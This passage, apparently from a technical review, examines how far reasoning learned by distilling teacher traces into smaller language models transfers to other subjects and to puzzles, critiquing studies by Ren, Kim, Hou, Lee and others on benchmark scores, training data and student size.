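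The proof needs strong assumptions. The student starts with an exact map of the maze, the teacher's RL has fully converged, and the test takes place in the same maze. The model also stores a separate number for each possible pair of consecutive steps, so it essentially learns a lookup table, which would not help it backtrack in a new maze. The theorem therefore shows that traces can pass on backtracking where finished solutions can't, but the backtracking it describes is extremely brittle. A real language model uses the same weights for many problems and might do much better, but experiments are needed to test this.

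### Tracing sentences back to the teacher

Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Where Did This Sentence Come From?*, tried to find out whether students still behave like their teachers on new problems. They had distilled students answer questions from AIME 2024 and GPQA Diamond and split the answers into sentences. They then fed each answer to the teacher, the original student and the distilled student, and recorded how probable each model found every sentence. For a sentence of n tokens with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the score is the geometric mean:

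$$p=\exp\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\log p_k\right)$$

Averaging in this way keeps long sentences from scoring low simply because they are long. Some invented scores for the egg problem show how the labels work:

| Sentence | Teacher | Original student | Distilled student | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Wait, let me check." | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.70 | Teacher |
| "6 boxes hold 36 eggs." | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.92 | Shared |
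| "Let me count up in sixes to be sure." | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.65 | Boosted |
| "The answer is 7." | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.70 | Student |

A sentence is "shared" if all three scores are close. Otherwise, if the teacher's and the original student's scores are far apart, the sentence is attributed to whichever model assigns it the higher probability. If those two scores are close, the sentence is "boosted", because distillation has changed how likely the student is to write something it could already produce.

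On new problems, teacher and boosted sentences together made up more than 70% of the distilled students' output on average, so the students didn't simply revert to their old style. Teacher sentences were especially common near the start, where a model analyses the question and plans its approach.

In two R1-distilled students with 7 and 8 billion weights, correct answers contained a larger share of teacher sentences than wrong answers, while boosted sentences, which reflect the student's existing habits, were more common in wrong answers. In LIMO-v2, a larger student trained on only 800 examples, boosted sentences were more common in the later parts of correct answers. Bringing out a student's existing habits therefore seems to help some models and not others.

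The link between teacher sentences and correct answers is weaker evidence than it looks. R1 is better at mathematics than the original students, so it will tend to assign higher probability to correct steps, whichever model wrote them. Correct answers would then contain more "teacher" sentences even if the student had never seen a trace from R1. Running the same analysis on a model improved by RL alone would show how much of the link is due to distillation.

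Liu and colleagues also used the method to choose training data, which is closer to a causal test. For each question, they picked the trace with the most teacher sentences. With R1 as the teacher and Qwen3-4B-Base as the student, the student averaged 58.7% on four mathematics tests, compared with 56.2% for traces picked at random. But picking the longest trace gave 57.9%, so length may account for about two thirds of the improvement.

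### More reliable, or able to solve more?

A student can improve in two ways. It can get more reliable at problems it already solved some of the time, or it can start to solve problems that were out of reach. Pass@1 mixes the two together, while pass@k for a large k mostly reflects what is within reach at all. If p_i is the chance of solving problem i in one attempt and there are N problems, then

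$$\text{pass@}k=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(1-(1-p_i)^k\right)$$

Kim and colleagues give an example with three problems. One model solves them with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.003, and another solves each with probability 0.5. The first has the higher pass@1, at 60% compared with 50%. With 256 attempts at each problem, though, the second is practically certain to solve all three, while the first solves about 85% of them on average.

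*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) reports that RL keeps a model within the limits of what its base model can solve, while distillation can take a student beyond them. Its example was the 7-billion-parameter R1-Distill student. This seems to be what the flexible view predicts.

Kim and colleagues tested whether the R1-Distill student could solve more problems because it had learned R1's reasoning habits or because it had gained mathematical knowledge from R1. To try to teach reasoning patterns without new knowledge, they trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on traces from QwQ-32B, another reasoning model, using only problems that the smaller model had already solved at least once in 256 attempts. Its MATH-500 score rose from 60% to 68%, but the original model overtook it as the number of attempts grew. The R1-Distill student of the same size stayed ahead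 of the original model throughout, and with 256 attempts it reached 70.0% on AIME 2025, compared with 56.7% for the original model.

The patterns-only student even seemed to lose the ability to solve some hard problems. Of 18 MATH-500 problems that the original model had solved between one and four times in 256 tries, the patterns-only student never solved seven, while R1-Distill never solved two. Some of these losses are luck. If the true chance of solving a problem is 2 in 256, an unchanged model would still fail all 256 attempts about 13% of the time, so two or three losses out of 18 would be unsurprising. Seven is more than that, but the sample is small. AIME 2025 is also a small sample, and the gap there between 70.0% and 56.7% is four problems.

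Kim and colleagues conclude that distillation expands the range of problems a student can solve only when it brings in new knowledge. Their experiment doesn't quite establish this. R1-Distill was trained on about 800,000 examples, while the patterns-only student was trained on fewer than 30,000, which came from a different teacher and covered easier problems. R1-Distill's training data therefore contained many more reasoning patterns as well as more mathematics. A fairer comparison would use the same teacher and the same number of traces, and vary only whether the student could already solve the problems.

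The 920-example model's results also fit poorly with their conclusion. Its pass@8 on HMMT was 65.0%, compared with 10.0% for its base model, and 920 traces seem unlikely to contain enough new mathematics to explain that gain. However, the base model might have caught up if both had been given 256 attempts instead of eight.

The Behavioral Hypothesis is compatible with either outcome. In Yu and colleagues' main experiment, training on correct traces raised Qwen3-4B-Base's score by 23.7 points on a single attempt, but by only 6.8 points when any of 16 attempts could count. Much of what the model learned was to solve reliably the problems it could already solve occasionally. This helps a user who asks once, but it is a smaller achievement than learning to solve new kinds of problem.

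### Matching effort to difficulty

A student model that had learned its teacher's way of reasoning should also reason longer when a problem requires it. Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?*, compared the length of models' reasoning with the time people took on the same arithmetic, logic and everyday reasoning problems. The correlation was 0.64 for R1 but only 0.34 for six R1-Distill students, lower than the 0.53 for ordinary chat models from the same families. The researchers conclude that the students copy the length of R1's reasoning without learning when length is useful.

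They go further and argue that distillation multiplies the length of a model's answers by a fixed factor of about 2.4, whatever the problem. That can't be the whole story. Their correlation uses the logarithm of length, and

$$\log(2.44\,C)=\log 2.44+\log C$$

for an answer of C tokens. A fixed factor adds the same amount to every value and leaves the correlation unchanged. Since the correlation was lower in the students, distillation must have lengthened some answers much more than others. The factor itself comes from a line through six points, one per student, based on averages over all the problems.

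The chat models also aren't quite the students' starting points. DeepSeek made the 7-billion-weight student, for example, from a base model rather than the chat version in this comparison. So the claim that distillation destroyed a sense of effort the students once had is less certain than the finding that they lack R1's sense of effort.

Human response times are also only one possible standard. At least one student, trained by Hu, Lu and colleagues, does adjust its effort between benchmarks. It wrote about 14,000 tokens per answer on the harder AIME 2024 and about 4,200 on MATH-500.

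Despite their poorly matched effort, the R1-Distill students averaged 90.0% accuracy in the response-time study, compared with 85.7% for the chat models. On syllogisms with made-up words, such as "The hak is not ik", they averaged 96.4%, compared with 83.9%. A student can evidently apply its skill to a new subject without also carrying over its teacher's way of matching effort to the problem.

### New subjects, familiar questions

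Nearly all the tests that support flexible transfer use short, self-contained questions in which most of the information matters. Among the egg problems, they resemble the ones about the vans and the batteries, where a habit of checking helps more than it does with the boxes of 6 and 9 or Maria's story. A gain in science after training on mathematics is good evidence that something useful has carried over, but it doesn't by itself show that the student can handle an unfamiliar structure or a page of irrelevant text.

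R1 is strong across many subjects but failed on most of Pan and Williams's stories, so even a student model that picked up all of R1's reasoning habits would probably get most of them wrong.

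## The view that transfer depends on training, data and the student's strength

The student trained on 920 R1 traces improved on a broad exam that includes law and psychology. But Huan and colleagues' long-trace student, trained on about fifty times as many problems, scored 27 points lower at following instructions. A third group of researchers thinks both results can be right, because what a student gains from imitation depends on how long it trains, what the traces contain and how capable it was before training. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) make the fullest case for this view in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*.

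### Scores that fall and then recover

They first reproduced the weak transfer. They fine-tuned Qwen3-14B-Base, the model Huan and colleagues had used, on 20,480 mathematics problems, each with one correct long trace from Qwen3-32B. After one pass over the data, the student's MATH-500 score rose from 77.8% to 90.5%. But its GPQA Diamond score rose only slightly, from 41.8% to 44.6%, and its score on IFEval, which tests instruction following, fell from 64.2% to 54.3%.

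Then they trained for eight passes, or 640 steps of 256 traces each, and tested the student along the way. These are averages over three training runs with different random seeds:

| Benchmark | Start | Step 20 | Step 80 (one pass) | Step 640 (eight passes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 77.8% | 68.2% | 90.6% | 95.3% |
| AIME 2024 | 14.7% | 24.3% | 48.3% | 66.0% |
| LiveCodeBench (code) | 37.5% | 15.5% | 42.0% | 54.5% |
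| GPQA Diamond (science) | 41.8% | 29.3% | 46.1% | 63.4% |
| MMLU-Pro (many subjects) | 61.8% | 40.8% | 71.5% | 74.2% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 64.2% | 35.6% | 58.2% | 68.4% |
| Tokens per GPQA answer | 1,000 | 23,300 | 17,000 | 9,000 |

The early dip looks mostly like a failure to stop writing. At step 20 the student's MMLU-Pro answers averaged 27,300 tokens against a limit of 32,768, so many must have hit the limit before reaching a conclusion. By step 640 the average had fallen to 4,100. A student seems to learn to start a long trace well before it learns to finish one. That would explain why most of the lost scores came back so quickly, since the student probably had the knowledge all along.

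Huan and colleagues trained for one and a half passes over the data, so they may have tested their student partway through the recovery. But the short training doesn't account for all the damage they found. Their student collapsed on tests of common sense and reading comprehension, which Ren and colleagues didn't run. Ren and colleagues also removed their student's thinking before scoring its answers on IFEval, so a stray "Hmm" in the thinking couldn't lower its score.

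The recovery in following instructions isn't universal either. After long training, two models reasoned better on other subjects but still followed instructions less well than at the start. Granite-4.1-8B, an IBM model, rose from 31.6% to 50.2% on GPQA over the eight passes, but its IFEval score fell from 55.2% to 42.3%. InternLM2.5-20B, from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, went from 51.1% to 46.9% on IFEval.

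Training on programming also transfers to other subjects. When Ren and colleagues replaced the mathematics traces with 20,480 programming traces, Qwen3-14B scored 60.3% on AIME 2024, not far below the 66.0% it reached after training on mathematics. Its GPQA score rose to 62.5%.

They also trained the same starting model with RL, using the same questions and the same number of updates (640). It reached 51.2% on GPQA and 19.7% on AIME 2024, far below the SFT student. This reverses Huan and colleagues' ranking on AIME, but I would not conclude that SFT is better, because the SFT student learned from a much stronger model and the two runs used different amounts of computation. As the researchers point out, RL results also vary a great deal with the reward and the budget.

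### Eight passes over few problems, or one pass over many

Eight passes involve more computation than one, and the benefit could have come from that alone. To check, Ren and colleagues fixed the number of steps at 640 and varied how the student met the data:

| Training | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA Diamond | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 examples, one pass, 32 per step | 92.9% | 48.0% | 45.4% | 46.8% | 59.8% |
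| 2,500 examples, eight passes, 32 per step | 94.9% | 61.7% | 51.7% | 59.9% | 63.4% |
| 20,000 examples, eight passes, 256 per step | 95.1% | 66.0% | 55.1% | 63.3% | 68.9% |

The first two students each processed about 20,000 traces, counting repeats. The one that saw 2,500 traces eight times scored 13 points higher on science questions than the one that saw 20,000 traces once. If repetition mainly led a student to memorise its training problems, it should have hurt performance on other subjects, but it helped on science.

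Variety still adds something. The third student did best, though it also processed eight times as many traces as the other two.

Too much training eventually causes harm. Sixteen passes over the data were fine as long as the learning rate shrank over time. When the rate was twice the usual value and never reduced, scores fell in every area, including mathematics, and answers grew longer again.

### Four kinds of training data

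Next, Ren and colleagues kept the training schedule and changed the examples. One dataset removed the thinking from each trace and kept only the tidy solution that Qwen3-32B wrote at the end. Another paired the same problems with human solutions, which were short, uneven in quality and sometimes missing steps. A third had no ordinary mathematics problems at all, only traces from the number game Countdown. The results for Qwen3-14B were:

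| Training data | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA Diamond | MMLU-Pro | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 77.8% | 14.7% | 37.5% | 44.1% | 61.8% | 64.2% |
| Long traces | 95.1% | 66.0% | 55.1% | 63.3% | 74.4% | 68.9% |
| Final solutions only | 82.4% | 17.0% | 40.3% | 48.3% | 69.1% | 71.7% |
| Human solutions | 74.8% | 14.0% | 20.4% | 38.4% | 59.0% | 52.8% |
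| Countdown traces | 91.5% | 41.7% | 43.8% | 53.0% | 65.4% | 61.3% |

Training on the human solutions lowered every score. A researcher who used only those solutions would conclude that SFT doesn't generalise, and some earlier studies did use such data.

The student scored 15 points lower in science and 49 lower on AIME when the thinking was removed from its training traces, although the problems and final solutions were the same. Most of what carried over to other subjects therefore came from the exploratory part of the trace. That part also made Qwen3-14B comply with more harmful requests. It complied with 53.7% of a set of them after training on long traces, compared with 20.0% before training and 23.3% after training on the final solutions alone.

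### Learning from a number game

Suppose a Countdown player has to make 73 from the numbers 4, 7, 19 and 30 (an invented example). A trace might start with 30 + 19 = 49 and 7 × 4 = 28, which add up to 77. That is 4 too high, and no numbers are left. The player could then backtrack and look for a way to make 77 without the 4. Taking 30 − 19 = 11 and 11 × 7 = 77 leaves the 4 to subtract, which gives 77 − 4 = 73.

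The trace contains a failed attempt, a reason for the failure and a better second attempt. It has almost no mathematical knowledge in it beyond arithmetic. Yet training on 20,000 such traces took Qwen3-14B from 77.8% to 91.5% on MATH-500 and from 44.1% to 53.0% on GPQA Diamond. (Elsewhere in the same paper the starting GPQA score is 41.8%, which would make the gain a little larger.)

This is some of the best evidence that a way of working can transfer, because a student can't learn geometry or chemistry from Countdown. The MATH-500 gain was also three times the gain from training on final solutions to real mathematics problems, so learning to write orderly answers explains only part of the gain.

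Training on Countdown traces didn't work for every student. InternLM2.5-20B, which has more weights than Qwen3-14B but is much weaker at mathematics, improved only from 53.7% to 54.5% on MATH-500. Its MMLU-Pro score rose by 13 points, but training on the short final solutions raised it by 14, so searching and backtracking probably had little to do with the gain.

Ren and colleagues conclude that a student needs enough knowledge to make use of the reasoning habits it picks up. That seems plausible, but Qwen3's earlier training may instead have already included plenty of long worked reasoning, which the game merely elicited. Both explanations predict the same scores. Repeating the experiment on a strong base model with fully published training data that contains no long reasoning would help to distinguish them.

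### Stronger and weaker students

Size made a large difference within one model family too. Ren and colleagues trained Qwen3 base models with 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion weights on the same long traces, and also on the final solutions alone. Subtracting one result from the other gives an estimate of what the long reasoning itself added, in percentage points:

| Student | MATH-500 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA Diamond |
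|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | −3.3 | −1.6 | −17.7 |
| 4 billion | +11.9 | +2.4 | −0.3 |
| 8 billion | +12.7 | −0.8 | +3.4 |
| 14 billion | +12.7 | +14.8 | +15.0 |

In mathematics, long traces helped every student with at least 4 billion parameters by about the same amount. In code and science, only the largest student benefited much. Training on the final solutions alone raised the 4-billion-parameter student's GPQA score from 14.6% to 38.2%, about the same as the 37.9% it reached after training on long traces. The starting score was well below the 25% expected from guessing, so the original model was probably failing to state its answers properly.

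The smaller students also hit the token limit more often. On GPQA, the 4-billion-parameter student averaged 18,800 tokens per answer, compared with 9,000 for the 14-billion-parameter student, so a higher limit might narrow the gap.

The 1.7-billion-parameter student gained little or nothing on most tests. Its AIME answers averaged 29,900 tokens, close to the limit, and on one number-theory problem it repeated the same check of three candidates dozens of times without settling on an answer. Its MMLU-Pro score rose from 22.0% to 33.7%, so the paper's statement that this student made marginal or negative gains on all benchmarks isn't quite right. Training on the short solutions again did slightly better, at 35.6%.

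Ren and colleagues compared how well the small student and the 14-billion-parameter student predicted the tokens of 11 long training traces, to see what the small one had missed. The larger student was much better at predicting words such as "therefore", "alternatively" and "wait". They suggest that the small student can learn the local calculations but not when to reconsider. The evidence is weak, because they counted how often each word appeared among the tokens with a big gap between the two students, and "therefore" appears often in any trace.

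Distillation can work for small students. DeepSeek's smallest R1-Distill student did well at competition mathematics, but it learned from about 40 times as many examples and started from a model specialised in mathematics. Shorter traces also help. In Yu and colleagues' main experiment, the same 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model improved a lot at mathematics after learning from a teacher with its thinking switched off. Kim and colleagues, in their study of where students store thinking, cite earlier findings that small students learn better from short solutions and get much worse after training on even a small number of long ones.

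### Solutions from a close model or a stronger one

Ren and colleagues took their traces from a stronger model. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, asked whether a model closer to the student would be a better source. They trained a copy of Qwen2.5-7B with RL on competition mathematics, then fine-tuned fresh copies of the original model on one correct solution per question. The solutions came from Qwen3-14B, from the RL-trained copy, or from a mixture of the two.

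All the students improved at mathematics by similar amounts. The researchers also tested them on 12 benchmarks from other areas, including science, planning and Chinese exams. The last column, which leaves out the two versions of MMLU-Pro, is calculated from their published scores:

| Training | Average of 12 tests | MMLU-Pro | MMLU-Pro+ | Average of the other 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 33.8 | 9.2 | 21.0 | 37.5 |
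| RL | 43.8 | 45.7 | 31.8 | 44.7 |
| SFT on the RL copy's solutions | 38.7 | 19.4 | 13.8 | 43.2 |
| SFT on 70% RL copy, 30% Qwen3-14B | 40.1 | 21.3 | 15.1 | 44.5 |
| SFT on Qwen3-14B's solutions | 34.9 | 1.1 | 0.8 | 41.7 |

Going by the first column, the close model was a better teacher than the stronger one, a 70/30 mixture was better than either, and RL did best.

But a score of 1.1% on MMLU-Pro can't reflect the student's knowledge, because the questions have up to ten options and guessing would give about 10%. The student must have written its answers in a form that the scoring program couldn't parse, or failed to finish them. Without the two MMLU-Pro tests, RL's lead over the 70/30 mixture shrinks from 3.7 points to less than half a point, and its lead over the Qwen3-14B data from 8.9 points to 3.0.

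Some of the remaining scores look erratic too. On C-Eval, a set of Chinese exams, the student scored 47.8% with 30% of its data from Qwen3-14B, 28.2% with 50% and 52.9% with 70%. Its knowledge is unlikely to have varied that much. The student was trained only once on each mixture, so these results give little support for the exact 70/30 ratio. Counting the answers that the scoring program couldn't read would show how much of the variation comes from formatting.

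### Matching the number of attempts

The comparison was also unfair because RL used eight attempts at each question, while SFT used one solution. Hou and colleagues therefore gave SFT more data, first matching the number of correct solutions RL had produced (about 39,600) and then the total number of attempts, right or wrong (about 138,000). The larger set included 98,600 wrong attempts, which still seemed to help, consistent with Yu and colleagues' findings on wrong traces.

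SFT on the full set from the RL-trained copy averaged 43.7 on the 12 tests, practically the same as RL's 43.8. SFT on a mixture with 10% from Qwen3-14B averaged 44.4. Hou and colleagues describe this as better than RL, but the difference is only about one standard error, even before accounting for random variation between training runs.

Formatting could also explain much of this improvement. At one solution per question, SFT on the close data trailed RL by 5.1 points, and 3.7 of those points came from the two MMLU-Pro tests. If more examples taught the student to format its answers properly on those tests, that alone would close most of the gap. The published results for the larger datasets give only averages across tests, so we can't tell whether this happened.

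Distillation from a stronger model worked less well, with the student averaging only 36.7 after training on 138,000 attempts from Qwen3-14B. SFT matched RL when it copied a model already trained with RL, but that still requires running RL first. When Hou and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen3-8B-Base as the student, the gap was smaller. RL averaged 42.5, an equal mixture 42.6 and the Qwen3-14B data 39.7.

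They also found that, for the same amount of computation, new attempts helped more than repeating old ones. This seems to contradict Ren and colleagues, whose student did better with eight passes over a few traces. Both results could hold if repetition matters most while a student is still learning to finish a long trace, and variety matters most once it can.

Hou and colleagues think variety helps because it includes rare methods. They had a language model label the method used in each solution. One attempt per question covered 101 methods, and eight attempts covered 132. Their idea is supported by a proof about a very simple network, in which each question has K correct methods and each test problem allows only one of them. SFT does well on test problems whose method makes up at least 1/log K of its training examples, but solves at most half of those whose method makes up 1/K or less. RL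 rewards every correct method equally, so it learns them all.

The egg problem can be solved by dividing 40 by 6 and rounding up, or by counting up in sixes. A student trained almost entirely on examples that use division would have little practice at counting combinations, which the boxes of 6 and 9 require. The proof assumes the network already knows every method and only has to learn when to use each one, so it doesn't show that a student can learn an unfamiliar method from a few rare examples.

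### The student writes and the teacher scores

On-policy distillation gets training text that is close to the student in a more direct way, by having the student write it. The teacher then supplies a probability for every possible next token at each position. Training lowers the following loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\;y\sim p_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\sum_t\sum_v p_\theta(v\mid x,y_{<t})\,\log\frac{p_\theta(v\mid x,y_{<t})}{p_T(v\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

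Here p_θ is the student, p_T is the teacher, and v runs over all possible next tokens. The inner sum is the KL divergence between the two models at that position, and it is zero when both give every token the same probability.

A cheaper version looks only at the token the student wrote and compares the two models' probabilities for it:

$$a_t=\log\frac{p_T(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{p_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

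Suppose the student has written "40 divided by 6 is about 6.7, so that's" and continues with "6", which it gave a probability of 0.5. If the teacher gives "6" a probability of 0.05, then a is about −2.3, and training makes that token less likely. If the student had instead written "7", and the student gave it a probability of 0.4 and the teacher 0.9, a would be about +0.8.

The teacher also scores the tokens after the mistake. If the student then writes "Wait", which it rarely does but the teacher often would, that token gets a positive score, so the student gets practice at recovering from its own errors.

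The large gains in the Qwen3 technical report came from adding on-policy distillation after the student had learned from off-policy data. They show that on-policy distillation works well as a second stage, but not that the extra skill would transfer when a problem's structure changes.

### How close should the teacher be?

The choice of teacher matters even in on-policy distillation, where the student writes the text it is trained on. *CompassOPD* (2026) used this method to train a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 student with each of two teachers from the newer Qwen3.5 family. One teacher scored 16.7 points higher than the other on average, yet the resulting students were almost equally good. A teacher from another family may assign a low probability to a token because the reasoning is wrong or just because its usual phrasing is different, and the training signal doesn't distinguish between the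 two.

In several studies of ordinary SFT, students also learned better from familiar text. *From Weeks to Hours* (2026) has each candidate teacher reword the same questions and measures how predictable the wording is to the student. The teachers with the most predictable wording trained the best students. In *TraceForge* (2026), traces written in the style of the student's model family beat the teacher's original traces by 3.7 and 7.1 points, with the same questions and answers. Choosing among one teacher's correct solutions seems to matter less. In *Don't Discard Your Rollouts* (2026), picking the solution most likely under the student gave about one point more on MATH-500 than picking the one most likely under the teacher.

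But some of the evidence conflicts with this. When Ren and colleagues replaced Qwen3-32B's traces with R1's, their 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 student did worse on AIME 2024 (40.0%, down from 47.7%) but much better on LiveCodeBench (42.1%, up from 31.0%) and GPQA (55.0%, up from 48.5%). The teacher from the student's own family was therefore worse for transfer than R1, which comes from a different company. The results also mean that an 8-billion-parameter student can gain more from long traces on other subjects than the table of student sizes suggests.

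*Every Token Needs Its Own Teacher* (2026) compared several teachers at each token and found that the most useful one was consistently far from the student. This makes sense because a teacher that predicts the same next token as the student has nothing to teach it there. A good teacher probably needs to write reasoning that the student can follow but differ from it on the important steps.

*Beyond Imitation* (2026) proposes a more direct test of whether a trace suits a student. The test gives the student the first part of a correct trace, has it continue from there several times, and measures how often it reaches the right answer. If the student can't finish the egg problem even after reading that 6 boxes leave 4 eggs over, the rest of the trace is unlikely to teach it much.

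### Showing the teacher the answer

Training on a trace can harm a student even when the student wrote the trace itself and reached the right answer. When a model can't solve a problem, developers sometimes show it the answer and ask for reasoning that leads there. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this practice in *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models*, using Qwen3-8B as both teacher and student. The model solved 935 mathematics problems twice, once without seeing the answers and once reasoning towards answers it had been shown. The researchers kept only the correct solutions from each set.

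Training on the solutions written without the answer left the student's MATH-500 score unchanged at about 95%, while training on those written with it lowered the score to 78.9%. On AIME problems from 2024 and 2025, the two students scored 71.7% and 44.4%, respectively. Length didn't cause the difference, because the solutions written without the answer still gave 95.0% when cut to the length of the others.

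Solutions written towards a known answer often state it near the beginning and then justify it. A trace for the egg problem might open with "the answer should be 7" and then find a calculation that fits. A student that copies this habit will struggle when it isn't given the answer. Lee and colleagues' student stated answers earlier on new problems and gave no answer on 7.4% of them, compared with 0.4% for the other student.

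Most of the drop in score came from the instruction to argue towards the answer. When the prompt showed the answer but told the student to derive the solution first, it scored 90.7%. With more neutral instructions, it scored within about a point of its normal result.

There was no penalty on multiple-choice knowledge and science tests. The student was already very good at mathematics, so the experiment mostly measures how training can damage an existing skill. Still, a filter that checks only the final answer would have passed all of these solutions, so two datasets that look equally good can have opposite effects on transfer.

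### What this predicts for V3 and for a small student

DeepSeek-V3 meets most of the conditions for good transfer. It is a strong model, and its developers used filtered solutions from experts they had trained themselves. It was trained for two passes over 1.5 million examples, which should have taken it well past any early dip. Even Qwen3-14B's instruction-following score, which was slow to recover, was back above its starting level after about 82,000 traces. But Ren and colleagues tested no mixture-of-experts model and nothing larger than 27 billion weights, so applying their results to V3 is an extrapolation.

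V3 learned from shortened solutions. In Qwen3-14B, training on final solutions alone transferred much less than training on long traces. It added about 3 points on code, 4 on science and 7 on MMLU-Pro, compared with 18, 19 and 13 for long traces. V3's training solutions kept some of R1's checks, so its gains on other subjects might fall between the two.

If this view is right, distillation should have helped V3 with both the stories and the bare expressions in Verbose ListOps, so D, the difference between the two gains, should be fairly small. V3 came last on the stories, which is some evidence against the view. It doesn't refute the view, because nobody knows how an undistilled V3 would have scored, and the studies behind the view used ordinary exam questions without long stories.

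A student with one or two billion parameters should do badly if it is trained on only tens of thousands of long traces. It will probably write at great length, repeat its checks and run out of tokens, both on familiar mathematics and on new subjects. It should do better when trained on short solutions. Far more data, or a starting model that is already good at mathematics, can also overcome these problems, as DeepSeek's smallest R1-Distill student shows. Even then, the comparison of student sizes suggests that the student's mathematics will improve well before its reasoning on other subjects.

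## Tests on puzzles and problems with unfamiliar structure

Most of the gains on new subjects come from exam questions, which keep a familiar form whatever the subject. The problem about boxes that hold 6 or 9 eggs is different because the usual method no longer works. Distillation should help very little on such problems if the student model has mainly learned solutions to familiar kinds of problem, but it should help on almost any puzzle with clear rules if the student has learned to search, check and backtrack.

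Chu and colleagues ran a test of this kind using a card game with changed rules, but their student model had been trained to imitate finished answers. Microsoft has tested a student trained on long reasoning traces.

### Phi-4 before and after distillation

The *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* describes how Abdin, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) created the reasoning model Phi-4-reasoning by fine-tuning Phi-4, a chat model with 14 billion weights, on more than 1.4 million prompts with traces from OpenAI's o3-mini. They then gave a copy of Phi-4-reasoning a short round of RL on about 6,400 mathematics problems to produce Phi-4-reasoning-plus.

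Their tests included three kinds of puzzle. A satisfiability problem lists conditions such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true" and asks for a setting of all the variables that meets every condition. With 20 variables there are about a million settings. A routing problem asks for the shortest tour through a set of cities. A calendar problem asks for a meeting time that suits everyone and also respects rules about buffers, priorities and time zones. *Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks* (2025), which introduced the satisfiability and routing tests, defines the difficulty of a calendar problem as

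$$1-\frac{\text{time slots that work}}{\text{all time slots}}$$

If only 2 of 40 slots work, the difficulty is 0.95, and a solver that guesses and moves on will nearly always be wrong.

Accuracy on these three puzzles rose by 30 to 60 percentage points over the original Phi-4. The gain on competition mathematics, which the training did target, was more than 50 points, so the puzzles improved by a similar amount. The student also got better at several more general tasks:

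| Benchmark | Phi-4 | Phi-4-reasoning | Phi-4-reasoning-plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (following instructions) | 62.3% | 83.4% | 84.9% |
| HumanEvalPlus (code) | 83.5% | 92.9% | 92.3% |
| MMLU-Pro (many subjects) | 71.5% | 74.3% | 76.0% |
| Kitab (share of matching books recalled from memory) | 8.2% | 4.9% | 6.3% |

The student's score for following instructions rose by 21 points, whereas Huan and colleagues' long-trace student lost 27. The first student's recall of books got worse, so its other gains probably don't come from knowing more facts.

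It is less clear how new the puzzles were to the student. Abdin and colleagues call them "nominally out-of-domain" because the training did not deliberately target them. *Phi-Reasoning* (2025), Microsoft's blog post about the models, cites these results as evidence that reasoning is a "transferable meta-skill". But the technical report lists logical puzzles among the training data. The developers also rewrote some programming problems as word problems, and these may have included finding an overlap between several schedules, a common programming exercise. They removed copies of many benchmarks from the training data, but their list of those benchmarks includes none of the three puzzle tests.

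A program generates the puzzles, so the student model is unlikely to have trained on these exact ones. But it may well have trained on similar ones, so the result is better evidence of transfer to puzzles that distillation didn't target than to puzzles with unfamiliar structure.

Model size can't explain the difference, because Phi-4 and its distilled version have the same number of weights. Answer length might, since Phi-4 could write at most 4,096 tokens, while the distilled versions could write 32,768. Searching for a satisfying assignment takes many tokens, so a model limited to 4,096 may fail even if its search method is sound.

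The RL version's answers were about 1.5 times as long as those of Phi-4-reasoning, and it scored about 15 points higher on AIME 2025. It gained only 5 points on routing, and the extra length didn't raise accuracy overall on calendars, satisfiability and mazes. This suggests that longer answers don't automatically help with puzzles, though going from a few thousand tokens to ten thousand could still matter much more than going from ten thousand to fifteen.

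*AlgoTrace* (2025) compares the internal activity of Phi-4 and its distilled version, Phi-4-reasoning, on a task of finding a path through a network. Activity linked to recalling the instructions and planning the final answer was more common in Phi-4-reasoning, while activity linked to breadth-first search, which explores a network one layer at a time, was more common in Phi-4. Distillation seems to have changed how the model organises its work more than it added algorithms, as the flexible view would predict.

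### V3 and R1 on puzzles of rising difficulty

One way to control for length is to give two models the same total number of tokens. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) did this with DeepSeek-V3 and R1, and with Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without thinking. It used four puzzles whose size N can be increased one step at a time, and a simulator checked every move.

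| Puzzle | Goal | Moves needed | Size at which R1 collapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move N disks to another peg without putting a larger disk on a smaller one | 2ᴺ − 1 | 9 disks (511 moves) |
| Checker Jumping | Swap N red and N blue checkers along a line | (N + 1)² − 1 | 4 of each colour (24 moves) |
| River Crossing | Get N actors and their N agents across a river without leaving an actor among rival agents unprotected | 11 for three pairs | 3 pairs |
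| Blocks World | Rearrange stacks of N blocks | Roughly proportional to N | 30 blocks |

V3 writes shorter answers than R1, so it gets more attempts with an equal token budget. Shojaee and colleagues counted a puzzle as solved if any attempt succeeded. Averaged over the four puzzles, the chat models did as well as the reasoning models or better at small sizes. The reasoning models did better at medium sizes, and all the models' scores fell to zero at large sizes.

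The results are most informative at the medium sizes, where many short attempts by V3 didn't make up for fewer long attempts by R1, even though the scoring favoured V3 by giving credit for a single success. So R1's advantage can't come just from the total amount of text. It probably matters that each step in a long trace can build on earlier steps, including failed ones, whereas a new attempt starts from scratch.

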